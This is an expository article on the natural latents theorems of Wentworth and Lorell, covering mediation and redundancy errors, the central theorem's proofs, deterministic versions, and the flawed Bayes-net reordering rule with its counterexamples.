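# Natural latents theorems and their published corrections

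## What is a natural latent, and how is its error measured?

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that meets two conditions. It accounts for all the dependence between separate parts of the data, and each part alone is enough to estimate it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Distant regions of the gas have nothing in common beyond the temperature, and a thermometer in any one region measures the temperature of them all. Natural latents are of interest because of a family of theorems about when two observers who model the same data differently must share a hidden variable.

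John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed these theorems, study how different minds come to use the same concepts. They first published their results as posts on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, starting in late 2023, and wrote up part of them as a paper in September 2025.

### Two models of the same data

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, pose the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observables, X1, X2 and so on. They agree on the probability of every outcome and on how to divide the data into X1 and X2, but Alice explains the data with one hidden variable, or latent, and Bob with another. Because their predictions are identical, no observation of X1 and X2 can settle which of them is right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy well known. Wentworth and Lorell ask what must be true of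 Alice's latent for her to be sure that Bob's latent determines it, when all she knows about Bob's is that it explains the dependence between X1 and X2. The same question comes up between a person and an AI system, and between a scientific theory and its successor.

The founding post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), defines a latent Λ over the observables X as any conditional distribution P(Λ|X), that is, any rule for drawing a value of Λ from the data. Λ need not be an unseen cause in the world. Both agents agree on P(X), which together with P(Λ|X) fixes the joint distribution of Λ and X.

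Someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, giving X1, and then another 1,000 times, giving X2. The bias, a list of six probabilities, is a latent whose rule maps the 2,000 rolls to the posterior distribution over biases. By the same definition, the number of sixes, a constant, and the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some day in 2033 are also latents. The two conditions determine which of these latents are natural.

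### Four measures of information

Neither condition has to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, using four standard quantities (logarithms are to base 2).

- The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value: 1 bit for a fair coin, about 2.58 for a fair die. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average entropy that Y still has for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, as a die roll determines whether the number is even.
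- The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much one variable tells about the other. A fair bit and a copy of it that comes out wrong 10% of the time share 0.531 bits.
- The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is how much X tells about Y for someone who already knows Z. It can be larger than I(X;Y). Two independent coin tosses share nothing, but anyone who knows whether they match can work out one from the other, so given that fact they share 1 bit.
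- The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) is the standard measure of how far a distribution P is from another, Q. From a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.74 bits; in the opposite direction it is 0.53. Besides this asymmetry, it does not obey the triangle inequality: P can be close to Q, and Q close to R, while P is very far from R.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions as diagrams, which are directed graphs of the kind statisticians call Bayes nets. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023), the post that sets out the notation, starts with a distribution P and uses a graph to claim that P factors in a certain way, whereas such graphs usually define a distribution. The arrows need not represent causation, and the chain A → B → C expresses the same claim as its reverse. The graph need not capture every independence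 in P, so if all the variables are independent, P satisfies every diagram over them. When the claim is only roughly true, its error is the KL divergence from P to the factored distribution.

Mediation is the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, the claim that the observables are independent of each other given the latent. Its error simplifies:

D( P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ) ) = E[ log P(X1,X2|Λ) / (P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ)) ] = I(X1;X2|Λ).

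A latent that satisfies this condition is a mediator. The die's bias is an exact mediator, because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

Redundancy is the claim that part of the observables already tells all that the whole tells about the latent. With two observables it takes two diagrams. In X2 → X1 → Λ, the factored distribution is P(X1,X2) P(Λ|X1), and the error is

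E[ log P(Λ|X1,X2) / P(Λ|X1) ] = I(Λ;X2|X1),

which is what the second batch adds about Λ for someone who has seen the first. The mirror image has error I(Λ;X1|X2). A latent that satisfies both is a redund, and a natural latent is a mediator and a redund at once, exactly or to within a stated error.

The two conditions pull against each other, since mediation sets a minimum on what a latent contains and redundancy sets a maximum. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, work out the errors at the extremes. A constant latent is a perfect redund, but its mediation error is the whole of I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 is a perfect mediator, but one of its redundancy errors is H(X1|X2), everything in the first batch that the second leaves unknown. For the die, if all biases are equally likely beforehand, the usual large-sample formulas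 give these approximate errors in bits:

| Latent | Mediation, I(X1;X2\|Λ) | Redundancy, I(Λ;X1\|X2) | Redundancy, I(Λ;X2\|X1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| The exact bias | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Pooled counts of each face over both batches | 23 | 28 | 28 |

The last row shows that pooled counts are a poor substitute for the bias. Anyone who has the pooled counts and the first batch can subtract to get the exact counts of the second, so conditioning on the pooled counts raises the dependence between the two batches from 15 bits to 23. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the same problem for single rolls. The problem comes entirely from the last digits of the frequencies. A bias drawn at random from the posterior is nearly the same list of numbers, but the draw adds noise to those digits. The post warns that the subtlest mistakes with natural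 latents tend to involve this difference.

The 2.5 bits in the row for the bias do not shrink with more data. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains this for a bias with one free parameter, such as a coin's. A second batch doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which amounts to half a bit however long the batches are. A six-sided die has five free parameters, which gives 2.5 bits. Longer batches share more information with each other, so the error becomes small by comparison. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly call the die's bias a natural latent only "to reasonable precision" in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024). Rounding the bias leaves less for a second batch to add but introduces some mediation error.

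The same 2026 post derives an identity that ties the three errors together for any latent and any pair of observables:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The redundancy errors sum to the information the latent carries about the observables, minus the information the observables share with each other, plus the dependence between them that the latent leaves unexplained. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information a pair of variables carries about a third is what the first carries plus what the second adds. The exact bias carries about 20 bits about the 2,000 rolls, and the batches share about 15. The difference of about 5 bits is the sum of the two redundancy errors, which are 2.5 bits each.

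### More than two observables

With n observables, mediation becomes the claim that all n are independent given Λ. Redundancy has a weak and a strong form.

Weak redundancy means that leaving out any single observable Xi loses almost no information about the latent, so I(Λ; Xi | all the others) is small for every i. The founding post used this form. Its example is a long series of die rolls, each treated as a separate observable, where 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias as 1,000.

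Under strong redundancy, any single observable gives nearly all the information about Λ that the full set gives, so I(Λ; all the others | Xi) is small for every i. For example, a thermometer in any one part of a bucket of water gives the temperature of the whole bucket. Individual die rolls fail this condition badly because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), by Wentworth and Lorell, handles this by chunking the rolls, with the first 500 treated as one observable and the next 500 as another. Wentworth and Lorell preferred the strong form from then on, because the weak form gives poor error bounds that grow with the number of observables. The two forms are the same when there are two observables.

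### The exact case

When all three errors are zero, the joint distribution of X1 and X2 is constrained in a way that is easiest to see in a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. Exact redundancy means that P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x2) for every pair (x1,x2) that can occur, so Λ has the same distribution in any two possible cells that share a row or column. Possible cells connected by a chain of steps along rows and columns form a block, and the distribution of Λ is constant across each block. Different blocks share no row or column, so either observable alone is enough to determine the block.

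Because mediation is exact, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. They also always agree on the block, so Λ must determine the block. Since Λ carries no information about the data beyond the block, X1 and X2 are also independent given the block alone. The block label is therefore itself a natural latent with zero error.

A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post gives an easy example: two strings of bits whose first halves agree and whose second halves are independent coin tosses. With two bits in each string the table is

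| | X2 = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

and the first bit is the block label. Information theorists had studied such labels long before. As *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) points out, the entropy of the block label is what Gács and Körner defined in 1973 as the common information of two variables: the most that two people can both extract, with certainty, from their separate observations.

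### Noise in the latent

Another natural latent in this table is Λ′, which consists of the block label and the result of a fair coin toss independent of the data. X1 and X2 are still independent given Λ′, and neither gives any information about the toss, so all three errors stay at zero. But H(Λ′|X1) is now 1 bit, and even someone who has seen both strings cannot determine Λ′. Each additional independent toss would add 1 bit to H(Λ′|X1) and leave the errors at zero.

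For this reason the literature has two versions of the concept. A stochastic natural latent is one under the original conditions, and may contain noise of this sort. A deterministic natural latent is one that each observable nearly determines. Its mediation error is the same as before, but its redundancy errors are the entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). Wentworth and Lorell write this condition as a diagram with two copies of the latent, Λ ← X1 → Λ, whose KL divergence works out to H(Λ|X1), and their 2025 paper takes it as the definition of redundancy. It is the stricter demand, because

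I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2) ≤ H(Λ|X1).

Every deterministic natural latent is thus also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

In an example from the 2025 paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. So the median is a good redund even by the deterministic standard. But it is a poor mediator, because a majority of heads could come from a coin that lands heads 51% of the time or 99%.

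Noise in the data destroys exact blocks. *Two Classical Answers* takes a fair bit and a copy of it, and replaces the copy with a fresh coin toss 1% of the time. Every pair of values can now occur, so the table is a single block and its label is a constant that carries no information, although the two bits still share 0.955 bits out of 1. Noise changes the error measures much more gradually. If Λ is the first bit, the mediation error is zero and the second bit leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about Λ, so a good deterministic natural latent exists even though the exact one no longer does.

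When the conditions hold exactly, the block label can replace any noisy natural latent without loss. It is much harder to determine whether some similar replacement always exists when the conditions hold only approximately, and the August 2025 proof failed on this question.

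## What did the theorems of 2023 and 2024 say, and how are they proved?

Wentworth and Lorell's first published theorems do not depend on the answer to that question. They take two latents over the same data, a mediator and a redund, and bound how much information the redund can add about the data beyond what the mediator provides. A natural latent can serve as either, and the other results follow from that.

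### The central theorem

In the founding post of December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell call this comparison the fundamental theorem. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund over two observables, and write X for the pair (X1,X2). In the exact case the theorem has three assumptions:

- mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0
- redundancy: I(Λ′;X1|X2) = 0 and I(Λ′;X2|X1) = 0
- independent latents: I(Λ;Λ′|X) = 0, which is the diagram Λ ← X → Λ′

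The conclusion is the diagram Λ′ → Λ → X, which means I(Λ′;X|Λ) = 0. Given Λ, Λ′ provides no further information about the data X.

Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2. Mediation means that information passes between the observables only through the pipe. If both observables carry the same information about Λ′, that information must have gone through the pipe, so it is in Λ too. In their gas example, Λ is the temperature and pressure, and Λ′ is whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, which a thermometer in either region shows. The theorem still holds if Λ contains far more than necessary, such as the position of every molecule in one of the two regions.

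The conclusion covers only the information Λ′ contains about the data. If Λ′ also includes the result of an unrelated coin toss, Λ need not determine that result.

### Why the two latents must be independent given the data

Alice's model gives the distribution of her latent for each value of X, and Bob's model does the same for his. Neither model contains both latents, so the models don't specify how the two are related once X is fixed, and therefore don't determine how much information Bob's latent gives about Alice's. The third assumption specifies the relationship by making the latents independent given X.

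Without this assumption the theorem is false. Let X1 and X2 be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let Λ be another toss, independent of both. Λ is an exact mediator because X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Let Λ′ record whether Λ and X1 match. Λ′ is independent of the data, so it is an exact redund. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X1, so I(Λ′;X|Λ) is 1 bit instead of 0. The independence error I(Λ;Λ′|X) is also 1 bit. According to the founding post, the assumption is there to exclude this kind of three-way interaction.

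There are two ways to make the assumption true. One is for Alice to resample her latent, replacing it with a fresh draw from its distribution given X, using randomness independent of everything else. The new latent is independent of Bob's given X, and it has the same joint distribution with X as the original, so its mediation and redundancy errors are the same. The other way is to use a latent that is a function of the data, such as the median of a batch of coin flips. If the data only nearly determine Λ′, the independence error is still small, because I(Λ;Λ′|X) ≤ H(Λ′|X).

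A drawback of resampling is that Alice's guarantee then applies to the copy, while the latent she started with may contain noise correlated with Bob's. In their March 2025 write-up, Wentworth and Lorell refer to "that pesky independent latents condition", and they later described it as an "ugly and confusing caveat" that ran throughout that write-up.

### The rules for combining diagrams

The original proof turns the diagrams that express the assumptions into the diagram that expresses the conclusion, using a few general rules that each add a known amount of error. Wentworth and Lorell prove the rules in an appendix to the March 2025 write-up.

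All of the rules rest on one fact about KL divergence. Put the variables of a diagram in an order such that every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one. The chain rule then splits the diagram's error into one term for each variable:

error = Σ I(Yi ; all earlier variables | parents of Yi).

Each term measures how much the earlier variables help predict Yi for someone who already knows Yi's parents, the variables with arrows into it.

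**Bookkeeping.** If every distribution that factors exactly over one graph also factors exactly over a second, then the second graph's error for any distribution P is no larger than the first's. To prove this, let Q be the distribution built from P's own conditional probabilities using the first graph. Q factors over the first graph, so it also factors over the second. Among all distributions that factor over the second graph, the one built from P's own conditional probabilities is the closest to P, so it is at least as close as Q. Adding an arrow to the first graph or merging two of its variables into one node produces such a second graph, provided the change does not create a loop.

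**The Frankenstein rule.** Suppose P satisfies two diagrams over the same variables, and a single ordering fits both. Then one can take each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram, and P satisfies the resulting hybrid. This follows from the sum above, because each term of the hybrid's error is a term of one of the original errors. The hybrid's error is therefore at most the two errors added together. This bound overcounts because the hybrid uses only one term per variable, while the simple version of the rule counts both.

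The **stitching rule** joins a diagram over the variables A and Y to a diagram over Y and B, along Y, when A and B are independent given Y. One ordering must fit both diagrams, and no variable in Y can have parents in A in one diagram and parents in B in the other. The error of the joined diagram is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors plus I(A;B|Y).

### The proof step by step

In this proof, the mediator Λ and the redund Λ′ are on opposite sides of the shared variables X1 and X2. The independence assumption allows the stitching step to join the two sides along X.

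1. *Stitch.* Join the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 to the redundancy diagram X1 → X2 → Λ′. In the result, both observables have Λ as their only parent, and Λ′ has X2 as its only parent.

2. *Add an arrow* from Λ to Λ′. This weakens the claim, but it means that Λ, X2 and Λ′ are now all connected to one another, which the next move requires.

3. *Reorder* those three variables so that Λ′ comes before X2. Their factors P(Λ) P(X2|Λ) P(Λ′|Λ,X2) multiply to the joint distribution P(Λ,X2,Λ′), and the chain rule lets one expand a joint distribution in any order. X1 still has Λ as its only parent.

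4. *Combine with the mirror image.* Repeating the first three steps with X1 and X2 exchanged gives a diagram in which X2 has Λ as its only parent. The ordering Λ, Λ′, X1, X2 fits both diagrams. By the Frankenstein rule one can take the arrows into X1 from the original and the arrows into X2 from the mirror image, which leaves Λ as the only parent of everything else.

5. *Merge* X1 and X2 into a single node X. The diagram is now Λ′ ← Λ → X, which expresses the same claim as Λ′ → Λ → X.

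The reordering in step 3 is valid because no arrow enters the group of three from outside. Wentworth and Lorell stated the general rule in 2023 without that condition, which made it false, as the next section explains.

The errors add up as follows.

| Step | Factorization | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch | P(Λ) P(X1\|Λ) P(X2\|Λ) P(Λ′\|X2) | I(X1;X2\|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1\|X2) + I(Λ;Λ′\|X) |
| Add an arrow | P(Λ) P(X1\|Λ) P(X2\|Λ) P(Λ′\|Λ,X2) | Falls by I(Λ;Λ′\|X2) |
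| Reorder | P(Λ) P(Λ′\|Λ) P(X2\|Λ,Λ′) P(X1\|Λ) | No change |
| Combine | P(Λ) P(Λ′\|Λ) P(X1\|Λ) P(X2\|Λ) | At most the sum for the two mirror images |
| Merge | P(Λ) P(Λ′\|Λ) P(X1,X2\|Λ) | Falls by I(X1;X2\|Λ) |

Let ε1 be the mediation error, ε2 a limit on both redundancy errors, and ε3 the independence error. Each of the two mirror images costs at most ε1 + ε2 + ε3, so the whole proof gives

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ 2(ε1 + ε2 + ε3).

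This is the bound that Wentworth and Lorell use. The table shows that it is looser than it has to be. The merge takes one copy of the mediation error off again, and the two redundancy errors can be entered separately:

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2) + I(Λ′;X2|X1) + 2 I(Λ;Λ′|X).

The founding post applies its bound to the coin flips of the previous section, with the coin's bias as Λ and the median of the first batch as Λ′. The only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median that remain once the second batch is known. With ε2 = 0.058, the bound is about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is also a valid bound, which follows directly from entering the redundancy errors separately. The actual value, by a normal approximation, is about 0.041 bits.

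Wentworth and Lorell's post has no correction to the theorem or its proof. Its only marked change is an addendum about uniqueness, dated 12 June 2024. A copy stored in May 2024 contains the same theorems and the same figure of 0.12 bits as the current version.

### More than two observables

With n observables, the proof has n versions of the stitched diagram instead of two. In each, a different observable has Λ as its only parent, and the Frankenstein rule combines them all. The bound becomes n(ε1 + ε2 + ε3), where ε2 now limits the weak redundancy errors. This growth with n led Wentworth and Lorell to the strong form in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*.

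The factor of n can matter less than it appears to, because the redundancy errors may shrink as n grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, with the exact bias as Λ′, a single roll adds about 0.0036 bits of information about the bias to what the other 999 provide. The thousand redundancy errors then sum to about 3.6 bits. Treating the same rolls as two batches of 500 gives two errors of 2.5 bits each, for a sum of 5 bits. Splitting the data finely loosens the bound more when mediation or independence is only approximate, because the bound counts the errors in those conditions once for each observable.

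### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

Let Λ be a natural latent, resampled if necessary so that the independence assumption holds. Λ is a redund, so the theorem applies to Λ and any mediator Λ″, and gives I(Λ;X|Λ″) ≈ 0. Every mediator therefore carries all the information about the data that Λ does. This makes a natural latent the least informative mediator, a property Wentworth and Lorell call minimality.

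Λ is also a mediator, so the theorem applies to it together with any redund Λ′, and gives I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≈ 0. This property is maximality, meaning that a natural latent carries everything about the data that any redund does. In the gas example, the temperature and pressure estimated from two regions can be recovered from any variable that accounts for the dependence between the regions, such as the complete history of all the gas between them. They also determine whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, because this can be determined from either region alone.

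Minimality uses the redundancy errors of Λ and the mediation error of the other latent, while maximality uses the mediation error of Λ and the redundancy errors of the other latent. In the die example, the exact bias has redundancy errors of 2.5 bits each over two batches of 1,000 rolls. Minimality therefore guarantees that an exact mediator misses at most 5 of the roughly 20 bits that the bias carries about the rolls. The first batch alone is an exact mediator, and it misses 2.5 bits.

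The converse also holds: if a mediator Λ is minimal, meaning that every mediator carries all the information Λ has about the data, then Λ is a natural latent. X1 is always an exact mediator between X1 and X2, and it satisfies the independence assumption automatically because it is part of the data. X1 therefore carries all the information Λ has about the data, which means that I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0. The same argument with X2 gives I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0. These are the two redundancy conditions, so Λ is a natural latent.

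This answers the question about Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator. Then she can be sure that Bob's latent carries everything hers does about the data, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Wentworth and Lorell call this guaranteed translatability. Alice's latent has to be a mediator because otherwise a constant would also meet the guarantee, since it carries no information that Bob's latent could lack.

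None of this shows that a natural latent exists. The founding post gives the example of two single flips of a coin of unknown bias. The bias accounts for the dependence between the flips, but one flip gives too little information about the bias for the bias to be a good redund. No other latent both accounts well for the dependence and is a good redund.

When natural latents exist, any two of them carry the same information about the data, because minimality applies in both directions. They can still differ in the noise they contain. To compare them, Wentworth and Lorell put each latent in a standard form, which replaces each value λ with the distribution P(X|Λ=λ). This merges values that imply the same distribution over the data and removes noise that is independent of the data. In the exact case, the standard form of a natural latent is equivalent to the block label from the previous section.

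The post also states, without proof, that a natural latent in standard form is always approximately a function of the data. This is true in the exact case, but in the approximate case it cannot mean that the latent has low entropy given the data. For example, the exact bias of a die is already in standard form, because each bias implies a different distribution over the rolls, and no finite number of rolls determines the later digits of the bias.

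The addendum of June 2024 proves uniqueness in a stronger sense for latents that do have low entropy given the data. If Λ and Λ′ are two such natural latents, then

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X) ≤ I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X).

The first term on the right is small by the central theorem, and the second is small by assumption. So Λ nearly determines Λ′, and by symmetry Λ′ nearly determines Λ.

### The deterministic version

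A month later, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell proved the theorem again with the deterministic redundancy errors. It became a statement about the latents themselves instead of what they tell about the data: a mediator nearly determines every redund. In quantities,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

A proof in entropies takes two steps. The first is to split the doubt about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that it would not:

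H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1).

The inequality holds because knowing Λ as well as X1 cannot increase the doubt about Λ′. It remains to bound I(Λ′;X1|Λ). Adding X2 to Λ′ cannot reduce what the pair tells about X1, so

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X2).

The last inequality holds because, once X2 is known, no variable can provide more information about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains about it. Substituting this bound into the line above gives the theorem.

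The deterministic theorem does not need the independence assumption, because each step of its proof is valid for any joint distribution of the four variables, however the noise in the two latents is related. In the coin-toss counterexample, Λ′ records whether Λ matches X1. Λ′ is an exact redund by the stochastic definition, but neither observable gives any information about it, so its deterministic redundancy errors are 1 bit each. The theorem therefore allows the 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ.

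Wentworth and Lorell give their proof in diagrams, using what they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose some diagram over X and other variables Z has error ε′, and X nearly determines Y. Then one can attach a copy of Y to the diagram with X as its only parent, and the error of the new diagram is ε′ + I(Y;Z|X), which is at most ε′ + H(Y|X). The proof starts from X1 ← Λ → X2 and uses the lemma twice, to attach one copy of Λ′ to each observable:

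Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′.

The error so far is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Dropping X1 and X2 from the diagram cannot increase the error, and leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ). The steps closely match those of the entropy proof and give the same bound. A reader pointed out a missing prime in the post's last image, which does not affect the argument.

Here too, the coin example gives 0.12 bits if one uses a single limit for both redundancy errors, as Wentworth and Lorell do in their September 2025 paper. Entering the two errors separately gives 0.058 bits.

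A contributor to LessWrong who wanted to understand the results later worked out proofs of both versions without any diagrams. The deterministic proof is much like the entropy proof above, with X1 and X2 replaced by any two separate parts of the data. The stochastic proof relies on a symmetry of mutual information. The amount by which knowing Λ lowers the information between X1 and Λ′, given X2, equals the amount by which knowing X1 lowers the information between Λ and Λ′, given X2. Written out,

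I(X1;Λ′|X2) − I(X1;Λ′|Λ,X2) = I(Λ;Λ′|X2) − I(Λ;Λ′|X1,X2).

When the latents are independent given the data, the last term is zero, so I(X1;Λ′|Λ,X2) ≤ I(X1;Λ′|X2). With the chain rule, this gives

I(X1;X2,Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2).

The quantity on the left is exactly the error of the diagram that Wentworth and Lorell reach after reordering, so the two proofs derive the same intermediate inequality in different ways. Adding the corresponding inequality for X2 completes the argument, as the Frankenstein rule does in the original. The diagrams are easier to extend to models with many variables, but the algebra takes only a few lines and does not depend on the diagram rules being stated correctly.

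Minimality, maximality and uniqueness also hold in the deterministic version, with H(Λ|Λ″) replacing I(Λ;X|Λ″). If two deterministic natural latents have mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε, the conditional entropy of each given the other is at most 3ε bits. Deriving this through the addendum, with its bound of 2(ε1 + ε2 + ε3), would give 7ε instead. When the errors are zero, the two latents are equal up to relabeling.

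The simpler theory covers fewer latents and excludes the exact bias of a die. Its proofs also cannot use resampling as a general tool, because replacing a latent with a fresh random draw may introduce noise that the data do not determine. In mid-2024 Wentworth and Lorell accepted these limitations because they expected most of the latents they wanted to use to be nearly deterministic.

In a footnote they caution that low conditional entropy may or may not imply that some function of the data equals the latent with high probability. A standard inequality of information theory shows that it does, because the best guess of the latent Y from the data X is wrong with probability at most half of H(Y|X), measured in bits. The converse is false, because the conditional entropy can be many bits even when the guess is wrong only 1% of the time, if the latent could take any of an enormous number of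 values in those cases.

### Two noisy copies of a bit

Let the redund B be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each flipped independently with probability 0.001. Knowing one copy leaves 0.0114 bits of doubt about B, so by the deterministic theorem, knowing an exact mediator leaves at most 0.0228 bits. Particular mediators leave the following amounts of doubt about B.

| Mediator Λ | Doubt about B, H(B\|Λ) |
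|---|---|
| B itself | 0 |
| X1 | 0.0114 |
| A fresh draw of B from its distribution given X1 and X2 | 0.0114 |
| B when the copies agree, its opposite when they disagree | 0.0208 |

The variable in the last row is an exact mediator because it has the same joint distribution with the data as B does. When the copies disagree, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so swapping the two values in that case leaves the joint distribution unchanged. This variable comes within about 10% of the limit, so the theorem's constants can't be improved much.

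The stochastic bound fails for the same variable, which violates the independence assumption. The stochastic redundancy errors of B are 0.0094 bits each. They are smaller than 0.0114 bits because they exclude the uncertainty about B that remains after seeing both copies. For an exact mediator independent of B given the data, I(B;X|Λ) is therefore at most 0.0188 bits. It is 0.0208 bits for the variable in the last row, whose noise depends on B. The deterministic bound of 0.0228 bits holds for every row.

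The theorem gives no such guarantee for a latent with a large mediation error. If Λ is a constant, its mediation error is the full 0.979 bits that the copies share. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about B to at most 1.002 bits, and the actual uncertainty is exactly 1 bit.

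## Which proof rule was wrong, and did the main theorem survive it?

The diagram proof of the central theorem has a step that reorders three variables, and the rule Wentworth and Lorell first published for such steps was false. The rule appeared on 16 November 2023, a month before the founding post, in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. That post lists it among the "bookkeeping rules", which cover minor inferences from a single diagram, and leaves most of those rules unproved.

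The rule is about complete subgraphs, groups of variables in which an arrow joins every pair. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the variables in such a group can always be reordered without increasing the error, provided the new order creates no loop. This is correct for a group with no other variables around it, because the chain rule lets P(A,B) be written as either P(A) P(B|A) or P(B) P(A|B). The rule fails because of arrows that enter the group from outside.

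### A counterexample with three bits

Let A and C be independent fair bits, and let B = A xor C, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The diagram A → B ← C stands for the factorization P(A) P(C) P(B|A,C), which holds exactly. An arrow connects A and B, so they form a complete subgraph of two variables, and the rule lets us reverse that arrow. This gives A ← B ← C, which stands for P(C) P(B|C) P(A|B).

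Only four of the eight combinations of A, B and C can occur, each with probability 1/4. But any two of the three bits are independent, so the new factorization gives all eight combinations a probability of 1/8. The KL divergence from the true distribution to this one is log(2) = 1 bit, which matches the general formula for the diagram's error:

I(A;C|B) = 1 bit.

The error rises from 0 to 1 bit. If A and C are strings of k independent fair bits, and B records whether they match at each position, the error rises from 0 to k bits, so a larger constant in the bound would not have fixed the rule.

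In A → B ← C, B is a collider because two arrows point into it. This diagram implies that A and C are independent when B is unknown, but learning B can make them dependent, as it does here. The other arrangements of three variables in a row (A → B → C, its reverse, and A ← B → C) imply that A and C are independent once B is known. Reversing one arrow of the collider replaced its independence condition with this one, which is false for these bits.

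### How a reader's proof exposed the error

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* ends with a proof of the central theorem as a worked example. In the comments, a reader whom Wentworth later thanked as "Oli" asked where the proof used the assumption that the two latents are independent given the data. Wentworth replied that the stitching rule needs it, because otherwise one variable could be the xor of two others and the stitching would fail.

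Oli suspected that the Frankenstein rule could do the same job without the assumption. The first attempt failed because the diagrams were not over the same variables, so Oli worked out two more bookkeeping rules. One adds a missing variable to a diagram, with arrows into it from all the others. This adds no constraint, so the error stays the same. The other splits a merged node back into its parts, with arrows between all of them. With these rules Oli could prove the theorem without stitching, though still with the independence assumption.

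Oli then found what looked like a better proof, which didn't need the assumption. If it had been right, Alice would never have had to resample her latent. Oli posted it and asked whether anything in it was invalid. For two observables, a mediator Λ, and a redund Λ′, the argument goes as follows.

1. Take the redundancy diagram X1 → X2 → Λ′ and add Λ, with arrows into it from X1, X2 and Λ′.
2. X2, Λ′ and Λ now form a complete subgraph. Reverse the arrow Λ′ → Λ, so that it becomes Λ → Λ′.
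3. X1, X2 and Λ also form a complete subgraph. Reorder them so that Λ comes first.
4. Use the Frankenstein rule to take the arrows into X2 from the mediation diagram, where Λ is its only parent.

In the resulting diagram, Λ is the only parent of X1 and of X2, and the parents of Λ′ are Λ and X2. Wentworth and Lorell's proof reaches the same diagram after its stitching step and one added arrow, so the rest of their proof would apply.

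The conclusion is false, as the coin-toss example in the previous section shows. In that example, X1, X2 and Λ are independent tosses, and Λ′ records whether Λ and X1 match. The argument breaks at step 2, which changes the diagram's error from I(Λ′;X1|X2), which is zero for the coin tosses, to I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ), which is 1 bit because Λ and Λ′ together determine X1.

Wentworth answered with a larger counterexample made of bit strings. Cut down to three places, it looks like this, where every letter is an independent fair bit:

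| Place | X1 | X2 | Λ | Λ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | s | s | s |
| 1 | a₁ | b₁ | m₁ | m₁ xor a₁ |
| 2 | a₂ | b₂ | m₂ | m₂ xor b₂ |

The observables share only s, and Λ contains s, so Λ is an exact mediator. Λ′ is an exact redund because m₁ and m₂ scramble everything in it except s. But someone with both latents can undo the scrambling and recover a₁ and b₂. So I(Λ′;X|Λ) is 2 bits, whereas Oli's version of the theorem implies it should be zero.

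This example is in one respect more damaging than the coin tosses, where neither latent has any information about the data on its own. Here each latent is both a mediator and a redund, so both are exact natural latents, and both carry the bit that the observables share. The theorem still fails without the independence assumption.

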